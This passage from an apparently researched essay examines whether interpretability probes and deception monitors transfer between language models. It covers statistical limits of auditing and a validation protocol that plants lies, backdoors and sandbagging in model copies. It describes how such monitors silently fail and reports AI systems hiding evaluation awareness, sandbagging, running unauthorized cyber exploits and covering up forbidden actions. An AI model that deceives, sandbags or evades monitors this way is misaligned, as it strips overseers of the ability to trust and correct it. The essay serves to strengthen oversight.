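1. Choose several hundred anchor inputs from the training data. They used 300 for most tasks and 600 for safety monitoring.
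2. Run the first model on the anchors. For each one, join the activations from all layers into one long vector.
3. Do the same for a new input, and compute the angle between its vector and each anchor's vector. With 300 anchors, this gives a list of 300 angles.
4. Train a linear probe on these lists, using labelled examples from the first model.
5. Run the second model on the same anchors, compute its own lists of angles, and apply the probe unchanged.

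The list always has one entry per anchor, whatever the model's width or depth. Rotating a model's activations or rescaling them uniformly doesn't change the angles, so the probe is unaffected by the same differences as CKA, but stretching the activations unevenly does change the angles. Layers with larger activations also have more influence, because Bakker and Louizos join the layers without normalising them.

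They tested three kinds of task. On trivia questions with two options, the probe predicts the correct option just before the model answers. In the safety task it predicts whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label the model's reply unsafe. On mathematical problems it predicts, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the final answer will be right. The table gives AUROC:

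| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Trivia, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Trivia, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The source model in the last column is the one whose probe worked best on the other labelled models, so the choice used no labels from the model under test.

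Equal width isn't enough for an ordinary probe to transfer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so a probe for one runs on the other unchanged. On trivia, such probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, with individual results from 0.20 to 0.70, while anchored probes averaged 0.94. An AUROC of 0.20 means the probe usually ranked positive examples below negative ones, so some probes were systematically wrong even though the average was near chance.

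The low score for TruthfulQA comes mostly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other models all performed near chance on it, although its own probe worked well. It was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions, with 56% correct. Across models and trivia datasets, the rank correlation between transfer and the receiving model's accuracy was 0.98.

One possible explanation is that the moved probes mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. Probes trained to predict that choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. If a model is nearly always right, its choice is a good guide to the correct option, but Llama-3.2-3B's choices were barely better than chance. Such a probe couldn't detect when a model knowingly gives a false answer, because it would label the false answer correct. Bakker and Louizos don't test this explanation.

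A probe for mathematical correctness also failed on GPT-OSS-20B, which was not among the models used to develop and select probes. Its AUROC was 0.52, compared with about 0.785 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself. Trivia probes worked on the same model, with an AUROC of 0.944, so success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

On MMLU questions, a probe transferred well from a small Llama model to a large one, but not in the other direction. The probe from the 1-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe was at chance on the smaller model, whose own probe reached only 0.68.

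AUROC also understates the loss from moving a probe between models when the probe is used as a monitor, which has to keep false alarms rare. With a threshold that flags 10% of safe replies, an anchored probe trained on the same model caught 82% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, and one from another model caught 64%. On Toxic-chat the figures were 66% and 53%. Setting these thresholds used labels from the receiving model, which an auditor may not have.

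Bakker and Louizos also checked how similarly the models arrange the anchors. They removed the anchors' labels and tried to match them between two models using only the distances between anchors. They recovered 21% of the 600 identities, compared with 0.16% for random matching. For models from different families, the figure was only 5–10%. This is good evidence that the models share a fairly coarse arrangement of the anchors.

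### Aligning only what the probes can read

A probe uses only a small part of a model's representation space. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that moving a set of probes between two models therefore requires the models to match only in the part of the space those probes can read.

Let W be a matrix with one probe in each row. If Wv = 0, adding v to an activation changes none of the probe scores. Treating activations as equal when they differ only by such a v gives a space with at most as many dimensions as there are probes, which Lee and Kondor call the probe-visible quotient. They prove that if two models' probes can produce the same set of scores on the same inputs, an invertible linear map connects the models' quotients, however much the models differ elsewhere. This holds because an activation's probe scores determine its position in the quotient.

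The theorem assumes that the second model has probes that give the same scores, but an auditor would be trying to find out whether it does. Lee and Kondor give a partial reason to expect such probes. They prove that if two models of equal width always give the same output scores, then under mild conditions an affine map connects their final-layer activations. They also prove an approximate version, but the argument covers only the last layer, and real models don't give identical outputs.

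In their main experiment, they trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and used unlabelled text to fit a regression from other models' activations to the visible space. The table gives AUROC for five of the probes, with a randomly initialised network as a control:

| Property | Qwen2.5-7B itself | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
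| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

For sentiment and toxicity, the moved probes did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the new model. The jailbreaking probe lost most of its usefulness on Mistral.

Mapping the full activations worked just as well for these properties, so the main benefit of the visible space is its diagnostics. One is the in-span fraction, which measures how much of a new probe's direction lies in the space the existing probes can read. A value near zero means the existing probes provide no support for moving the new one.

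Another diagnostic is how distinct the probes are. Suppose two probes are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). To recover the second coordinate, we subtract the first score from the second and multiply by 100, which also multiplies any difference in their errors by 100. Adding near-duplicate probes can therefore make the alignment less reliable.

Lee and Kondor also define a silent-failure rate, the share of properties that have an in-span fraction below 0.05 but still reach an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three receiving models when the full activations are mapped. This was 5 of 21 properties with all 11 probes and 8 of 21 with only five. The name is misleading because these monitors worked on the test data, although without labels there was no reason to expect them to work.

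The in-span fraction can be a poor guide to how well a probe transfers. A privacy probe had a fraction of only 0.014, yet it reached 0.93 on Mistral with a full map. The jailbreaking probe was one of the 11 that lay entirely within the visible space, but it reached only 0.67. A low fraction is a good reason to collect labels before trusting a monitor, but labels are still needed when the fraction is high.

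Several of these properties depend more on the text than on the model. Two models that process the same film review both need to represent whether it is positive, and a separate text classifier could detect whether it is positive without looking inside either of them. Transfer of a lie detector would be more informative, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model that produced it represents as true.

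### Lies and hallucinations

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used 48 anchors to move deception probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The models answered questions about 24 facts, either honestly or after being told to lie as part of a fictional game. Probes from one model had an average AUROC of 0.933 on the others. The average was 0.821 when the second model's lies came from a different prompt, a bluffing game.

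But the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87–0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed. From Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Phi-3 may be sensitive to the padding, but Nyoma leaves the cause open. The direction also failed to steer Qwen. Adding it never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored truthful answers.

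These models were small and were told to lie, and a probe could partly be detecting the instruction. The results are weak evidence about a model that deceives without being told to.

Probes for hallucinations (fluent but false answers) have transferred poorly between models. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one model's activations and applied them to another's, getting an AUROC of 0.47–0.52 over five pairs of models. Features based on the distances between tokens within an answer raised this to 0.62–0.67. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times, reached about 0.75 without using activations. Their full method, which learns such relations between tokens from several models at once, did better than existing detectors on new models. Still, any transferred probe should have to beat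 a method that uses only the model's outputs.

A deception probe can also fail on the model it was trained on. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and below chance on other data. A perfect map to a second model would transfer this failure, and researchers could easily miss it if they tested the moved probe only on the kind of lies used to train it.

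In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated such failures in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that a probe restricted to a few well-chosen principal components of its training data did almost as well on new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. The directions that ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of the training examples.

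Finding the right components without labels from the new data is harder. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples that activated each component most and least, and judge whether the contrast looked like a general form of deception. Keeping the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on a dataset about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

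## What each auditing plan needs measured

A deception probe that works fairly well on a new model may be good enough to choose conversations for a person to read, but not to certify that the model never deceives anyone. How much universality an auditor needs therefore depends on the plan. Researchers have proposed or tried at least five:

| Plan | What has to be true | What tests it | What doesn't | What failure looks like |
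|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse a catalogue of interpreted features on a new model | The new model has each feature, with the same triggers and effects | Matching latents one by one and ablating both | CKA, SVCCA, average match rates | An old label ends up on a latent that does something else |
| Port a monitor | The property is linearly readable in the new model, and the transfer finds the right direction | Labelled examples from the new model | Whole-layer scores, success on other properties | The moved probe is near chance, while a new probe works |
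| Study a small model in place of a large one | The large model works the same way and has no relevant features of its own | Predicting the effects of ablations in the large model | Equal outputs, high similarity between layers | The predictions are wrong, or the behaviour exists only in the large model |
| Compare a fine-tuned model with its base | Features that look unchanged still mean and do the same things | A crosscoder checked for artefacts, plus ablations in both versions | CKA between the versions, the share of common latents | The new behaviour uses old features, so the list of changes omits it |
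| List all features to show that a dangerous one is absent | The model has a definite set of features, and the list is complete | Agreement between dictionaries for the same model, recovery of planted features | Reconstruction error, agreement between models | The model shows the behaviour although the list has no feature for it |

Reusing a catalogue would save the most work. The auditor would label the features of one model and carry the labels over to the next, much as Olah and colleagues imagined with their periodic table. The closest thing to a success is a finding by Kissane and colleagues, reported by Lindsey and colleagues, that SAEs trained on a base model largely work on its fine-tuned versions. This supports reuse between versions of one model, but it is not evidence about a successor trained from scratch, where auditors would have to check each latent. Mislabelled latents would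 be hard to notice. The label "chess" could end up on a latent for Latin, as with the matched neurons in the earlier example.

Porting a monitor requires less. As Lee and Kondor argue, the two models need to match only in what the probes can read. The best test is to run the moved probe on labelled examples from the new model, alongside a probe trained on that model. If both do badly, the new model may not represent the property in a linearly readable form. If only the moved probe does badly, the information is there but the transfer failed. The second case occurred when Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for mathematical correctness to GPT-OSS-20B. The moved probe still produced a score for every solution, so an auditor without labels would have seen no sign of the failure.

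Studying a small model in place of a large one saves computation, and it may be the only option for outsiders who can't run the large one. Bakker and Louizos suggest developing labelled probes on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and using them on one with 70 billion, which worked well for MMLU questions. A more ambitious plan is to work out how the small model does something and assume that the large one does it the same way. This requires the two models to agree at the algorithmic level, and the 2024 study of circuits across scale provides some support for that. It also requires the small model to have every relevant feature of the large one, which is doubtful, since Lindsey and colleagues found signs that new features appear as models grow. A small model that lacks a dangerous capability may well lack the features behind it.

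Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base, much as a software reviewer might read only what changed since the last version. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. They consider fine-tuned models important because, according to many theoretical arguments about risk, fine-tuning makes models more dangerous, especially when it uses reinforcement learning. The plan saves work only if auditors can skip the features that look unchanged. Skipping them is risky because a few thousand of the shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet had unrelated or opposed directions in the base and fine-tuned versions. An L1 crosscoder can also make shared features look new.

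A fine-tuned model could also behave badly without any new features, by using an old feature in new situations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for this by running the base model's SAE on both models with the same prompt and checking which latents are active in only one. They suspect crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation. Neither method would flag a problem the base model already had, so the base model needs its own audit.

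Listing all features is the most demanding plan. Paulo and Belrose quote Elhage and colleagues' hope to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Olah's later hope that this could establish, for example, that "a model will never lie". Agreement between two models can't show that a list is complete, because both dictionaries may lack the same features. Agreement between dictionaries for the same model is more relevant, but it is often low. Even a complete list might not show that a model will never lie, since it could deceive by combining ordinary features. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes a similar view from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to do so "tells us little".

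### If only weak universality holds

Under weak universality, a catalogue would be of little use for a separately trained model, although it could still work for fine-tuned copies.

An auditor may be able to port a monitor between two models that have different features, because the same property can be linearly readable in both. But the auditor has to test each property separately. Studying a small model can still suggest hypotheses about a large one. The small model's general algorithm may carry over even if its particular features and circuits don't.

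Neither comparing a fine-tuned model with its base nor listing a model's features requires separately trained networks to learn the same features, because auditors train a new crosscoder or SAE for each model. But this doesn't solve the main problem with the plan to list all features, which arises within a single network.

Auditors can avoid the need for universality in other plans too, by rebuilding their tools for every model, but they still have to assume that the same methods will work. For example, many tools rely on concepts corresponding to directions in activation space, and Henry points out that we would need different methods if this stopped being true of a superintelligent model.

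Rebuilding also takes computation and labels. Sentiment labels are easy to get because the same film reviews can serve for every model. Labels for deliberate deception are much harder to get because the auditor needs confirmed examples of the new model deceiving someone. Porting a deception monitor would therefore save a lot of work, but the shortage of labels also makes it difficult to check that the monitor still works.

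### Twenty features and 300 cases

Suppose an audit depends on 20 features, and each one carries over to the new model with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 carry over is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so the audit will probably lack at least one feature, and on average it will lack two. To have a 90% chance of keeping all 20, each feature would need a probability of about 0.995.

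Features are unlikely to be equally reliable. In Duan's experiments, updates damaged privacy probes about seven times as often as refusal probes. If 16 of the 20 features are certain to carry over and the other four each have a 50% chance, the average probability is still 0.9, but the probability of keeping all 20 falls to 0.06.

Failures may not be independent either. If all 20 features depend on one map between the models, a bad map could lose them all at once. In the extreme case, where the features always succeed or fail together, the auditor keeps all 20 with probability 0.9 and loses all 20 with probability 0.1.

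The calculation also assumes that the audit needs every feature. If any one of three features is enough to detect a behaviour, and their failures are independent, at least one carries over with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. It is therefore worth building in several ways to detect the same behaviour, provided that they don't all rely on the same map or the same training examples.

Now suppose an auditor tests a detector on 300 independent cases in which the feature is known to be present, and it misses none of them. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

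p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. With a single miss, the bound rises to about 1.6%. With no misses in only 30 cases, it is 9.5%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The bound applies only to cases of the kind tested. If all 300 cases are lies about trivia that the model was instructed to tell, the bound does not apply to a model that hides its intentions without being instructed to.

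The bound also depends on what counts as a case. Suppose the 300 cases are 100 transcripts from each of three models that researchers trained to deceive. The 1% bound might hold for further transcripts from these three models. But an auditor who wants to know how well the detector will work on a different deceptive model has only three independent cases, and zero misses in three gives a bound of 63%.

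### Why averages mislead auditors

The features that matter most to an auditor may be rare, and they barely affect an average over a whole dictionary. Suppose a dictionary's 16,384 latents have an average match score of 0.90 with those of another model. If the 20 latents for dangerous behaviour score only 0.20, raising them to 0.90 would increase the average by less than 0.001. This worry is realistic because the latents without counterparts in Paulo and Belrose's study tended to be the rarest ones.

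Rare behaviour also makes a monitor hard to test, because the better a model behaves, the fewer natural examples an auditor has to test with. Bakker and Louizos tried their safety probes on three newer models, which gave unsafe replies to only 1.0–4.8% of the BeaverTails prompts. In a test set of 200, that is between two and ten unsafe replies. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, so the probe could be fairly good or worse than chance.

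Other important features may have little variance. As we saw from the CKA formulas, a feature with 1% of a layer's variance can disappear while the score stays at 0.999. A feature can also be present in only one model. The two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet shared about 99% of their latents, so an auditor looking for such features wants to read the other 1%.

Averages over probes can also hide individual failures. When Duan updated models with LoRA fine-tuning, the median loss of AUROC was only 0.037, but 14% of the probes fell below 0.70, his cutoff for a usable probe. The losses were concentrated in particular combinations of property and layer.

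AUROC is itself a kind of average, because it covers every possible threshold, while a monitor runs at only one. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a million replies produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones, so a practical monitor may need a lower rate. Duan found that probes for high-stakes requests lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the median share of positive examples they caught fell by 12 percentage points.

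### A validation protocol

A good test would measure how often the tool fails on cases like those the auditor cares about. It could have five steps:

1. Fix the rules in advance. Write down the layers, the map, the matching rule, the threshold and what will count as a failure before running anything on the new model.
2. Plant known behaviours. Fine-tune copies of the new model to lie about a topic, hide a backdoor or underperform on purpose. Include clean copies as controls, and use several training methods for each behaviour.
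3. Have the auditors examine all the copies without knowing which have a planted behaviour.
4. Intervene on the matched features. Ablate each feature in the old model and its partner in the new one, and check whether the outputs change in the same way. Do the same with random partners.
5. Report every miss, including features with no match, separately for each behaviour. Give the number of models and transcripts tested, as well as the false-alarm rate on the clean copies.

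The first step prevents researchers from choosing the cutoff or layer that makes the transfer look best. Before the main run, Duan decided that a loss of 0.05 in AUROC would count as a large drop and that he would compare only probes that started at 0.75 or above. He later varied the cutoff for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07. At every cutoff, quantization caused large drops in fewer than 7% of cases and fine-tuning in more than 35%, so the conclusion didn't depend on the exact number. Bakker and Louizos similarly chose their probes before introducing any models from outside their original pool. Otherwise, the failure on GPT-OSS-20B might have led them to pick a different source model.

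Planted behaviours make up for the shortage of natural examples, and the auditors know the right answer. Ding and colleagues proposed a counter-audit for similarity scores based on the same idea. Anthropic researchers have used planted behaviours to test a tool that translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), AI agents investigated an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the data used to make the model misaligned.

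A behaviour planted by a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to detect than one that developed over a long training run. Using several training methods reduces this problem but can't remove it, so the bound from 300 successful cases applies only to planted behaviours.

An auditor who plans to suppress a behaviour or explain what causes it needs the interventions, because matched latents can have different effects. Li's ablations showed this even for two SAEs trained on the same model. An auditor who only wants to detect something could skip this step.

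Auditors should also compare the moved tool with a tool built on the new model and with a method that reads only the model's outputs. They should compute the measurements themselves, on inputs the developer hasn't seen, because a developer could train a model to produce almost any CKA map.

A validated monitor may no longer work after the model is fine-tuned, so Duan recommends checking it again by default. To decide which monitors to check first, he trained a predictor on information available before the update, such as the type of update and the properties of the original probe. It ranked the damage better than simple averages over past cases in three of four tests, including one with types of update it had not seen. When a monitor fails, realignment without labels is a sensible first repair to try.

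### What laboratories do now

Developers already run probes on models that the public uses. Bakker and Louizos cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes that help prevent misuse of Google's Gemini. Developers usually build such probes for a single model, and a new model may need new labels, a new choice of layer and new validation.

The large interpretability teams have also moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team says it now prefers to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and to judge its progress by empirical results.

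When Anthropic audits models before release, it uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into text. Its two parts each start as a copy of the model under study. One part turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both parts to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve during training.

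During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, which was important because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

This practice depends very little on universality, since Anthropic can train a new autoencoder from each new model. Moving an autoencoder between models might not work well anyway, since a tool of this kind lost much of its accuracy on larger models in the *VERS* experiments. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer Anthropic technique to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including ones that don't appear in its output.

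In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

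The team's activation-to-text tools underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many techniques are new, that researchers poorly understand how well they work, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.
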